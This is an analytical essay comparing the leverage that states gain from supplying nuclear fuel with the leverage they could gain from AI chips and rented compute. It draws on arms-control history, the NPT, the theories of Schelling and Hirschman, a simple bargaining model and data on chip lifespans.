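# Bargaining power from AI compute compared with bargaining power from nuclear fuel

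## Nuclear fuel, AI chips and the comparison between them

A state has leverage over another when it can change that state's conduct by attaching conditions to a supply it values. Nuclear fuel is the classic case in arms control. The few states that could make it offered it to others in exchange for admitting inspectors and giving up the means of making bombs. Some researchers now propose that the United States and its allies use AI compute in the same way. AI compute means the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence models, and the processing those chips deliver. On the surface the two industries have little in common, and how far the comparison holds depends on how each one works.

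### From uranium ore to fuel, and to bombs

Uranium itself is not scarce. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) brochure *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) describes it as about as common as tin. Miners extract ore that contains 0.03% to 20% uranium. Mills near the mines crush it and treat it chemically to produce yellowcake, a powder that is more than 80% uranium.

Most power reactors cannot run on yellowcake because it contains too little uranium-235, the isotope that does most of the splitting and so releases most of the heat. Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different weights. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Most power plants need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, and enrichment raises the share to that level. First, a conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas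 when warm. An enrichment plant then feeds the gas into centrifuges, cylinders that spin so fast that the heavier uranium drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so the plant passes the gas through a long series of them.

In the last step, fabrication, a factory converts the enriched gas into uranium oxide, presses it into pellets about a centimetre across, bakes them at over 1,400°C and packs them into metal rods. Fuel stays in a reactor for three to six years. The operator replaces a quarter or slightly more of it about once a year, so a country that runs reactors has to keep buying fuel.

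Centrifuges can also enrich uranium beyond 5%. Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 counts as low-enriched, and anything from 20% up counts as highly enriched; bombs use about 90%. A state that can make its own reactor fuel can already do most of the sorting needed to make bomb material, as a rough count shows. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. If a plant lost none of the 7, it would have to remove about 825 uranium-238 atoms to reach 4%, a typical level for reactor fuel, and only about 167 more to reach 90%. Real plants do lose some uranium-235, so the exact figures differ.

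The other route to a bomb starts with used fuel. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium. According to the IAEA, spent fuel is 96% uranium, 1% plutonium and 3% waste. Reprocessing separates out the plutonium, which can be used in new reactor fuel or in a weapon. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2021), calls enrichment and reprocessing the two most threatening steps, because collecting enough of the explosive material is the hardest part of building a bomb. The Center adds that every step of the cycle, including these two, is also part of a peaceful programme. Building an enrichment plant therefore doesn't prove what a government intends, but a fuel supplier can give the government a reason not to build one.

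### The bargain

The political offer dates from 1953, before most of the world's reactors were built. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the United Nations General Assembly that year, the American president Dwight Eisenhower proposed that governments with stocks of uranium and fissionable material contribute some of it to a "bank" under a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity in places short of power. Eisenhower wanted to move early because the American monopoly had already ended and the knowledge that several nations now had would eventually reach others, "possibly all others".

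Eisenhower's speech offered less of a bargain than its reputation suggests. He named no promise that recipients would have to make, and he saw it as an advantage that the plan could begin before a worldwide inspection system was agreed. The agency he proposed, the IAEA, was founded in 1957. The full exchange of peaceful technology for restraint came only with the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), whose text the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes.

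The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members agree under Article II not to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III they accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that this material stays in peaceful use. In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

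Article III, paragraph 2, of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is less famous but matters more for leverage. It bars members from providing fissionable material, or the equipment for making it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to the material. Such states therefore had to accept inspections whichever member they bought from.

The bargain restricts members less than this outline implies. The treaty does not mention enrichment or reprocessing by name, so a supplier that wanted a customer to forgo them had to obtain that promise separately. Article X also allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The members kept this clause when they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

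### From chip design to rented computing

Most AI chip designs are American. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) traces the supply chain from design to manufacture. Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design processors with thousands of small cores that work in parallel, which suits the matrix multiplications that take up most of an AI model's running time. The best known type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. The designers have their chips made in outside factories, chiefly those of TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. A leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and keeping the share of defective chips low takes know-how that money alone does not buy.

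The factories depend in turn on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that use it. One of these machines costs $250 million, according to Reuters (*The $250 million ASML 'printer' behind Nvidia's chips*, 2026).

A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so manufacturers stack memory chips and mount the stacks right beside the processor. This arrangement is called high-bandwidth memory. Joining the processor and memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging, has also become difficult and specialised. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counts extreme ultraviolet lithography, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging among the steps for which buyers have few or no ready substitutes.

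Server makers then build the finished units into racks for data centres, which supply the electricity, cooling and networking. Many users rent chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, commonly at a price per GPU-hour. Carpinelli and colleagues list OpenAI and Anthropic among the AI developers that have relied largely on renting. Users may be in a different country from the chips, an arrangement known as remote access. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that remote access can make control over cloud services a separate bottleneck, whoever owns the hardware.

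During training, the chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The result is a file containing the weights. Once training is over, anyone with this file and enough chips to run the model can use it.

### The analogy and its limits

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares the supply chains for nuclear fuel and AI chips. It argues more broadly that governments can control compute in ways they cannot control the other inputs to AI, because data, algorithms and trained models can be copied freely. Outsiders can detect large-scale training because it takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. Chips are also physical objects that sellers can withhold and inspectors can count, and very few companies make them.

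An appendix to the paper compares AI chips with uranium. Mining produces yellowcake, which enrichment turns into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, fabrication produces chips, which developers use to train a model below or above some level of capability. Each process is slow and expensive, and outsiders could in principle monitor it. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest that a regime could track chips from the factory to the data centre, using serial numbers and tamper-proofing, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. They see one advantage for compute, in that some steps in the chip supply chain have a single company, whereas each dual-use item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reuses the appendix's diagram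 to support an international agreement on chips.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge where the parallel between AI chips and nuclear fuel fails. In a footnote, they make the concession most relevant to leverage: because a chip processes data, it corresponds to a centrifuge rather than to the material being processed, and a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant. If that is right, exporting chips is more like selling the machines that make fuel than selling the fuel itself, and nuclear suppliers were generally far more reluctant to sell the machines. Reactor fuel is used up, so the customer has to buy more, while a chip keeps working after delivery for any purpose its owner chooses. Renting out chips by the hour is closer to the fuel trade, because the supplier keeps the machine and sells only its output.

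Chips are also harder to detect than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, so border guards can screen for them and inspectors can use the radiation to identify the exact material. Chips emit no such radiation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats this point and concludes that diversion of chips is harder to catch by passive means. Inspectors also learn less from finding a chip than from finding a cylinder of uranium, because the level of enrichment narrows down what the uranium is for, while a highly capable AI model has a much wider range of uses.

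A chip supplier can lose its hold on a customer if a third party publishes a trained model's weights. A person with moderate skill can download them and skip the training run, and running a model takes far less compute than training it. No nuclear supplier faced quite this problem. Knowing how to design a bomb has seldom been enough to build one, because the would-be builder still lacks the material. Sastry and colleagues concede that nothing in nuclear proliferation clearly corresponds to the release of a model's weights.

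Klyman and Piliero (2024) go further in *AI and the A-bomb*, accepting that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs but arguing that the important similarities end there. They argue that nuclear programmes have a sharp line between civil and military use and that AI has none. They overstate how sharp the nuclear line is, since they treat reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, while the IAEA describes it as a way to recover fuel. Their claim about AI is harder to dispute, because the same system can help one user design a drug and another a nerve agent. A commentary in AI Frontiers, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, calls the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel" and objects that a cartel could not control AI, which has no input as excludable as enriched uranium. That argument rests partly on the claim that nuclear technology depends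 on geographically concentrated raw materials, but uranium ore is found all over the world. The capacity to enrich it was scarce, and that was an industrial bottleneck of the same general kind as the one in advanced chips. How long the chip bottleneck will last is a separate question.

### What the nuclear comparison is for

Even so, Gibbons (2026) judges in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear analogy has "won out" over dozens of others for AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history or institutions for lessons about AI. They fall into four groups: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Older works tend to focus on the 1940s, when scientists anticipated the bomb, while recent ones turn more often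 to the IAEA, the NPT and arms control treaties. The comparison therefore has its own literature, but the count doesn't measure how many experts find the comparison convincing, because Hatz selected only works that use it.

Hatz's main finding is that most of these uses do not require AI and nuclear technology to be much alike. Some authors borrow concepts, such as deterrence, and adapt them. Others look for warnings, often in the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and one interpretation is that it did so because the plan would have locked in the American lead. Still others cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to show that governments have at least considered drastic measures before.

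A proposal to trade chips for restraint is more vulnerable than any of these, because it assumes that a mechanism which worked with nuclear fuel will also work with chips. The two supplies must therefore be alike in the features that make the mechanism work. The proposal also assumes that the mechanism did work with nuclear fuel. Sastry and colleagues point out that few states have acquired nuclear weapons and that no act of nuclear terrorism has occurred, and they say the nuclear regime likely deserves some of the credit. It may, but military alliances, the cost of a weapons programme and lack of interest could account for much of the same record, and the regime consists of inspections and treaty promises as well as fuel. Judging how much the fuel contributed requires looking at individual cases. Both the nuclear record and the plans for AI raise the question of when control of a supply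 can secure another state's restraint.

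## How control of a supply becomes bargaining power

A government that controls a supply can refuse to sell it in order to keep another state weak or slow, which is called denial. It can also practise conditional supply, selling only while the buyer keeps agreed terms. The two policies may use the same export licences and officials, but only conditional supply gives the buyer a reason to change its conduct.

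### Denial and conditional supply

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes brute force from coercion in war. Brute force takes, holds or destroys something regardless of what the opponent wants. Coercion gets the opponent to hand it over, and it works only if the opponent can avoid harm by giving way.

Schelling's example of jail applies well to export controls. A government that uses jail to keep criminals off the streets measures success by how many it locks up, but one that uses jail to discourage crime measures success by how few it has to lock up. Likewise, a policy of denial succeeds when the goods stay out of the other country, while a policy of conditional supply succeeds when the buyer receives the goods and keeps its promises.

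Schelling adds that brute force can achieve only what needs no cooperation from the other side. Denial can therefore keep chips or centrifuges out of a country, but only the buyer's government can decide to open its records, admit inspectors or close a plant.

A supplier that refuses to sell regardless of the buyer's conduct has nothing to offer in return for compliance. The buyer gets no supply either way, so it does better to continue the activity the supplier objects to and avoid the burden of complying. A supplier that always sells also gives the buyer no reason to comply, because the buyer receives the goods whatever it does.

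Refusing to supply a rival may still be the right policy for a government that only wants to slow that rival down. A ban can also become an offer if the supplier says what the buyer must do to end it and the buyer believes the supplier will follow through. As Schelling observes, the difference often lies in the intent rather than the instrument.

### Where dependence comes from

The economist Albert Hirschman had already studied how trade creates this kind of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Economists largely ignored the book when it appeared and have only lately returned to it, according to *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*. The book's best-known idea is the influence effect, in which a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself. Hirschman measured a partner's dependence by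 how much poorer it would be if the trade stopped. A country that could buy the same goods elsewhere at a similar price is not dependent in this sense, however much it imports.

Russian reactor fuel matters much more to some of its buyers than to Russia. Many power plants in eastern Europe use VVER reactors, a Soviet design that needs fuel assemblies of a particular shape. Helmeci and Goldman (2025), in *Reframing the U.S. Role in a New Nuclear Renaissance*, estimate that Europe's move away from Russian fuel, excluding Ukraine, would cost Russia about $433 million a year. That is a small loss for Russia, which earns far more from oil and gas, but some of its customers would have lost a large part of their electricity without the fuel.

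Those customers escaped by developing a second supplier, which took about thirty years. Westinghouse, an American reactor company, began work on compatible fuel assemblies in the 1990s. Ukraine tried them in one reactor in 2005 and stopped buying Russian fuel in 2020. Bulgaria, Finland and the Czech Republic signed contracts with Westinghouse in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. European Union research programmes put a little over €30 million into the later stages of this work, a small sum compared with the value of the power plants it protected.

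Hirschman focused mainly on pairs of countries. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Farrell and Newman study networks, in which a state can have power over countries it hardly trades with. They argue that businesses seeking efficiency tend to route money, data and goods through a few hubs. One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, when banks had few other practical ways to arrange international payments.

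A government with authority over such a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose guards could see every inmate. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as using one's position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

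A government that holds a hub can use it as leverage only if its laws let it give orders to the companies that run the hub. Farrell and Newman find that the United States could make internet companies hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to make them exclude other countries. When several governments share control, as with SWIFT, they have to agree before they can shut anyone out. The same is true of AI chips, whose supply chain depends on American, Dutch and Taiwanese companies.

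Farrell and Newman exclude from their theory commodities that have many sellers and need no shared infrastructure. Uranium ore roughly fits that description, but enrichment and advanced chipmaking do not. The theory explains who can harm a target better than it explains when the target gives in. Explaining that requires looking at the choice from the buyer's side.

### A simple model of leverage

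The model below is a simplification made for this comparison and does not come from any of the authors named here. It treats the buyer as a single decision-maker that weighs everything on one scale, and it leaves out pride, domestic politics and habit. It uses five quantities:

- v is the value of the supply to the buyer.
- a is the value of the buyer's best alternative, which may be another seller, home production or doing without.
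- c is the cost to the buyer of giving up the activity that the supplier wants to stop.
- p is the chance, as the buyer sees it, that the supplier punishes refusal by cutting off the supply.
- q is the chance, again as the buyer sees it, that the supplier rewards compliance by providing the supply.

A buyer that complies has the supply with chance q. A buyer that refuses keeps it only if the supplier fails to act, which has a chance of 1 − p. Complying therefore raises the chance of having the supply by q − (1 − p), or p + q − 1. Having the supply instead of the best alternative is worth v − a. The expected gain from complying is the product of the two, and the buyer complies if that gain is larger than the cost:

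(p + q − 1)(v − a) > c

The left-hand side measures the supplier's leverage, meaning the largest sacrifice it can obtain.

Suppose that v − a is 100, p is 0.8 and q is 0.9. The buyer has a 90% chance of the supply if it complies and a 20% chance if it refuses, so leverage is 0.7 × 100, or 70. The supplier can obtain any concession that reduces the buyer's payoff by less than 70. If a rival then offers a slightly worse product, reducing v − a to 30, leverage falls to 21, although the original supplier's threats and promises are as believable as before.

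If p and q add up to 1, the supplier has no leverage, however valuable the supply is, because the buyer's conduct doesn't change its chance of being supplied. This happens when the supplier denies supply unconditionally (p = 1, q = 0) or provides it unconditionally (p = 0, q = 1). It also happens when the supplier is so erratic that the buyer expects an even chance of a cut-off whatever it does (p = q = 0.5).

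Iraq in the 1990s came close to this point. In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly uses captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings to reconstruct how Iraq's leaders viewed international sanctions. He finds that Iraq destroyed its programme to build nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction and admitted inspectors, but never made a full disclosure. Its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". On that view, p was near 1 and q near 0, and defiance would leave Iraq no worse off than compliance.

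Pauly argues that governments and scholars pay too much attention to threats and too little to the promise that compliance will bring relief. He cites counts in which American threats succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on the method. These figures show that a powerful state cannot rely on its strength to get its way, but they do not prove his explanation. Threats may also fail often because governments make them mostly in hard cases.

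He also describes an "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a threat more believable can make the promise of relief less believable. In the model, a supplier might tighten its laws until a cut-off is certain to follow a refusal, raising p from 0.8 to 1. If the same laws make it harder to restore supply, and q falls from 0.9 to 0.6, leverage drops from 70 to 60.

A supplier's bargaining power depends largely on how much it would lose by cutting off a customer. It would lose sales, and it might face retaliation or lose the customer for good. Buyers will doubt a threat if carrying it out would hurt the supplier more than their refusal to meet its demands. In Hirschman's terms, a supplier seeking bargaining power should sell something that matters much more to the buyer than to itself, as Russia did with reactor fuel.

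However, a supplier that would gain from a cut-off has the opposite problem. It may see the buyer as a rival and welcome any excuse to hold it back, so the buyer is likely to believe the threat but doubt that compliance would be rewarded. Schelling similarly writes that coercion can work only if the victim's pain gives the coercer little satisfaction compared with what the victim can do for it.

### Fuel burns, chips last

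The model treats a cut-off as a single event, but its effect depends on what the buyer still has the next day.

Reactors run out of fuel slowly because operators replace only part of it each year. In *Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, a study for the United States Department of Energy, Neff and Jacoby (1979) estimated how long a country's reactors could run if deliveries stopped completely. Without new uranium, most of the major nuclear countries of the time could have kept their reactors running for three to six years, and countries with small programmes for somewhat less. Even a halt in enrichment would have taken up to several years to reduce electricity output significantly.

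Neff and Jacoby call this delay the "flywheel effect". It came partly from large stocks, which may be larger or smaller today, and partly from the length of the production process. A reload took more than twenty months to pass from the mine to the reactor, so a lot of fuel was already being processed when the uranium supply stopped. A stoppage in fabrication, the last step, would have affected the buyer sooner. The buyer would also have struggled to borrow finished fuel from a neighbour, because assemblies made for one reactor generally do not fit another.

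This delay gives both sides time to negotiate and the buyer time to look for another supplier. It also weakens the threat somewhat, since a government may care less about a power shortage that its successors will face. But unless the buyer finds other fuel, an expensive plant will eventually stop producing power.

Chips that a buyer already owns do not stop in this way. How long they last is disputed, partly because AI data centres on the present scale are so new. In 2025 SpaceDaily reported that a Meta study of training its Llama model found a 9% annual failure rate. It also reported that critics put the chips' realistic life at two or three years, while Nvidia defends a figure of four to six. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes a loss of about 30% a year, based on Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 and whose 18,688 GPUs lasted 2.8 years on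 average before failing.

Titan looks like a poor guide to newer machines, because many of its original units failed unusually early and the replacements installed in 2017 did better. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that operators of Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, run its GPUs 85% to 94% of the time for five to six years and then move them to lighter work for several more. According to the blogger Sean Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Companies have an interest in making their equipment sound durable, but a loss of about 10% a year seems a reasonable working estimate.

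Old chips lose their market value quickly. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) tracked second-hand prices on eBay and found that by March 2026 a V100, an Nvidia chip released in 2018, sold for $60, 99.4% less than its original price. The newer A100 had lost 84.2%. But the paper's purpose was to show that such discarded chips can still run a language model with 70 billion parameters.

Owners often scrap working chips for economic reasons. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that when a data centre has a limited supply of power, each old chip takes up electricity that a newer one would use to do several times as much work. But an owner under an embargo cannot buy newer chips, so it has good reason to keep the old ones running for as long as they work.

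A cut-off erodes the buyer's position relative to others that continue to buy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This rate applies to new chips, but if additions keep growing at a steady rate, installed compute, meaning all the chips already in place, ends up growing at about the same rate.

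Two rival countries might each start with 100 units of installed compute. If one receives no new chips for two years and loses 10% of its remaining compute each year, 81 of its units will still work. If the other's compute grows 2.5-fold each year, it will reach 625 units. The first country will then have about 13% as much compute as the second.

Most of that decline comes from the rival's growth. Even if none of the country's chips failed, its relative position would fall to 16% of its starting level after two years. With the higher loss rate from *GATE*, it would fall to 8%. If the rival's fleet grew only 1.2-fold a year, the country's position would fall to 56% over the same period.

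Chip suppliers have the most bargaining power while the world is building data centres quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which implies that at least two-thirds of the stock at the end of that year was less than a year old. A country's share of the world's compute would have fallen sharply if it had been cut off from that year's sales. If growth slows, existing chips will keep their relative value for longer, so a cut-off will matter less.

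The effect of a cutoff also depends on what the buyer wants from its chips. Two years without deliveries would badly hurt a government that wants to train the world's most capable models, but might barely affect one that needs only enough compute to run a model it already has. Better software could even let that second government do more with the same chips. The supplier cannot take back chips it has delivered, so it gives away much of its leverage if it ships a large order at the start of an agreement. Spreading the same order over several years leaves it something to withhold.

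Remote access to computing is more like fuel than purchased chips are, because the customer uses up the processing as it arrives. A provider can close an account at once, and the customer cannot stockpile computing hours, so a cutoff takes effect years sooner than it would with reactor fuel. The provider also knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, while an exporter lacks this information about chips it has sold. The provider's knowledge is a form of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

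| | Reactor fuel | Chips the buyer owns | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer has left after a cut-off | Fuel in the reactor, in stock and in production | All its working chips | Models and data it has already copied out |
| When the service ends | When stocks run out, possibly after years | It continues, and shrinks as chips fail | At once |
| Main loss | Electricity | Ground relative to rivals that still buy | The ability to train or run models on those chips |

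A provider of rented compute can lose leverage in a way that a fuel supplier cannot, because a customer that has finished training a model can download the weights before the provider closes its account and then run the model elsewhere. A government that fears a cut-off also has good reason to buy chips outright, even at a higher price, so the states over which renting would give the most leverage may be the least willing to rent.

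### What leverage requires

The model and the differences in timing imply five conditions for turning control of a supply into lasting restraint.

1. The buyer has no good substitute. This condition weakens with use, because a cut-off, or even the fear of one, encourages the buyer to find or build an alternative. Neff and Jacoby warned in 1979 that doubts about fuel supply were pushing countries towards their own enrichment and reprocessing plants, the very facilities that suppliers hoped to discourage. Before the First World War, Germany responded to Britain's hold on undersea telegraph cables by trying to develop wireless, as Farrell and Newman recount.

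2. The suppliers are united. If two countries sell equally good products, v − a is close to zero for each of them alone, because the buyer can simply switch. Acting together they may have leverage of 70 or more. Each also has a temptation to break ranks, since it could take all of the other's sales.

3. The supplier can see whether the buyer complies. Suppose that it cuts off the buyer whenever its inspectors report a violation, and that they detect 60% of real violations but also wrongly accuse 20% of buyers that comply. Then p is 0.6 and q is 0.8, and the multiplier p + q − 1 is only 0.4. In general, under this policy, the multiplier equals the rate of detection minus the rate of false alarms. Inspectors who do no better than guessing leave the supplier with no leverage at all, even if it always acts on their reports.

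4. The buyer believes the threat. Besides a cost that it can bear, the supplier's government needs the legal power to stop its own companies from selling. A buyer has reason to doubt a threat that depends on passing a new law over the objections of exporters.

5. The buyer believes the promise. Pauly finds that targets of coercion worry about three things: that the other side will use the same punishment for a different demand, that a third party will punish them anyway, and that honest disclosure will invite new threats. During the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the United States separated its nuclear demands from its complaints about Iranian missiles and foreign policy, and Iran accepted limits and inspections. In 2018 the United States withdrew and restored its sanctions, which gave every later negotiating partner a reason to set q lower.

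Because the model multiplies its terms, strength in one condition cannot make up for the complete absence of another. Even a supplier that meets all five has to offer more than c, the value the buyer places on what it gives up. That value may be small for a country that wants electricity and has little interest in the bomb, but it is much larger for a government that believes the forbidden activity protects it from attack. Pauly observes that states seeking nuclear weapons often believe this, and are especially reluctant to give in when the demand comes from the country they fear.

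## How concentrated nuclear fuel supply has been

A supplier can attach conditions to a sale only if its customers have few alternatives. The United States tried to become the sole supplier of both uranium ore and enrichment, which nuclear programmes needed. Its attempt to control ore failed within a few years, but it controlled enrichment for about two decades, until its customers found other suppliers or became suppliers themselves.

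### The attempt to control uranium ore

In 1944 the United States and Britain founded the Combined Development Trust to buy up rights to the world's uranium. General Leslie Groves, who led the American bomb project, wanted to secure ore for his factories and keep it from other countries, above all the Soviet Union. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), his staff compiled information on more than fifty countries. In 1945 the Trust obtained exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo.

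That December, in a secret memorandum to the Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, Groves (1945) reported that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of the uranium then being produced. The group's share of future supply was much smaller. Of the large, lower-grade deposits ready for early commercial development, the British Empire held 60% and Sweden the rest. Of the deposits that a country might develop in ten years or more, regardless of cost, the Trust's group held only 35%, and Russia and Argentina held the other 65%. Groves concluded that complete control was impossible.

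He still expected the Soviet Union to struggle, because its ore was so expensive to extract. But the Soviet government took most of its first ore from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, invested heavily in mines at home, and by 1948 had enough to enrich uranium on an industrial scale. It tested a bomb the next year. According to *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, a 1983 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the United States dropped its plan once it realized that the plan was politically unrealistic and that uranium existed in many more places than anyone had known.

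Control of ore would have been more effective for restricting a country's electricity supply than for preventing it from building bombs, because a bomb programme needs so little ore. Groves assumed that an atomic project would need at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. *Evaluation Of Selected Features Of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law And Policy* (1980), a report by the US General Accounting Office, estimates that one large power reactor needs about 6,000 tons of uranium oxide over its life. A supplier with 97% of the world's ore could leave a country's power stations short of fuel, but the other 3% might still be enough for a determined government to arm itself.

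Uranium mining remained fairly concentrated for decades. In 1978 Australia, Canada, South Africa and the United States mined about 75% of the uranium produced outside the communist countries, and Canada at one point banned exports to Japan and Europe until it had settled the terms of safeguards. Buyers could still approach at least four countries for ore, but usually only one for enrichment.

### The American monopoly on enrichment

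The industry measures enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which reflect how much uranium a plant processes and how far it raises the share of uranium-235. According to *Uranium Enrichment*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, a kilogram of 5% fuel takes roughly 8 SWU to produce, and a typical large reactor needs about 140,000 SWU a year.

In the 1940s and 1950s the United States built three enrichment plants, in Tennessee, Kentucky and Ohio, to make highly enriched uranium for weapons. They used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers and consumes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Few countries could afford such plants. The American plants soon had far more capacity than the military needed, so the government could sell enrichment cheaply to power companies at home and abroad.

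Under Atoms for Peace, the programme that followed Eisenhower's speech, the United States shared reactor technology but kept enrichment secret. According to SIPRI, it did so because an enrichment plant could give its owner material for bombs and would also end the owner's dependence on American fuel, a dependence the United States relied on to enforce its controls.

The United States worked to preserve that dependence. In 1955 it objected to a plan for Britain to help France build a diffusion plant, citing a wartime agreement on nuclear secrets, and the talks collapsed. When six European countries considered building a joint plant, the United States offered them plenty of cheap enriched uranium, which discouraged the project. In 1960 it classified its centrifuge research and asked Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to do the same.

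From the late 1950s to the mid-1970s, American plants were the main source of enriched uranium for commercial reactors outside the communist world. Under the generous standard contract, the United States promised to meet all of a particular reactor's enrichment needs for up to 30 years. The customer sent non-binding estimates and could ask for extra deliveries with 180 days' notice. According to GAO, this arrangement helped non-proliferation because customers had less reason to build their own plants and American controls came with the fuel.

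The American monopoly was incomplete even at its height. A country could avoid the need for enrichment by choosing a reactor that runs on natural uranium, such as the Canadian heavy-water type. Some governments that wanted bombs built their own enrichment plants. France opened one between 1964 and 1967, after failing to find partners. China completed a plant that the Soviet Union had helped it start, and used the product in its first bomb in 1964. American market power therefore mattered most to countries that wanted affordable fuel for ordinary power stations.

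### How customers became competitors

European governments began looking for an alternative to American fuel while it was still cheap and reliable. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo, which combined their work on centrifuges in a joint enterprise, Urenco. A committee of the three governments decides sensitive questions, such as where to build plants and whether to share technology, and each government has a veto.

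France led a rival group, Eurodif, which in 1974 decided to build a diffusion plant at Tricastin in southern France. Diffusion plants had to be very big to make a profit, so France needed partners to share the cost and promise to buy the output. Italy, Belgium and Spain took shares, and in 1975 Iran acquired 10%. The partners were entitled to part of the enriched uranium but had no access to the technology.

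The Soviet Union broke the American monopoly when it signed a contract to enrich uranium for France, and by the early 1970s it had also signed contracts with West Germany, Sweden and Britain. It made socialist countries return the spent fuel from uranium it had supplied, so they could not keep the plutonium in that fuel. It did not ask this of the West European utilities that bought its enrichment services, probably at least partly because they had other suppliers.

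Meanwhile the United States made its own offer less attractive, largely for commercial reasons. Late in 1972 it stopped signing long-term enrichment contracts for nine months while it rewrote the terms. Under the new contract, a customer had to commit eight years before the first delivery, pay part of the price in advance, and buy fixed quantities for the first ten years whether or not it needed them. The government wanted predictable demand so that private companies would invest in enrichment. Foreign customers learned that Washington could change the terms of their main fuel supply on its own.

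The new terms coincided with the Arab oil embargo of 1973, which sharply increased orders for nuclear power stations. By July 1974 the United States had promised all the enrichment its plants could deliver. The next month it stopped taking orders, and did not resume for nearly four years. Foreign suppliers quickly benefited, establishing themselves among its customers during that time. Export licensing also slowed after a new agency took it over in 1975, which added to doubts about American supply.

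In 1980 GAO concluded that American reliance on enrichment as a tool of non-proliferation had become "outdated and unrealistic". In 1979 the United States had contracts for about 71% of the enrichment needed abroad, but the Department of Energy expected that share to fall to 43% by 1990. If current plans went ahead, foreign plants would have enough capacity by the mid-1980s to serve every foreign customer the department then had under contract. American plants were running at about 40% of capacity, and GAO expected a worldwide glut.

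The United States could have lost leverage while still holding 71% of the market, because that share reflected past sales, many of them under long contracts. Spare capacity in Europe and the Soviet Union could reduce American leverage before any customer left. GAO's timing was uncertain because it relied on construction plans, some of which it acknowledged might be cancelled, but its reasoning about alternatives did not depend on the exact date.

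GAO argued that the United States should keep linking fuel supply to customers' conduct but stop expecting to dictate it. It also saw a benefit in competition, because a country that can buy from several reliable sellers has less excuse to build its own enrichment plant, and a plant that several stable countries own together is harder for any one of them to misuse.

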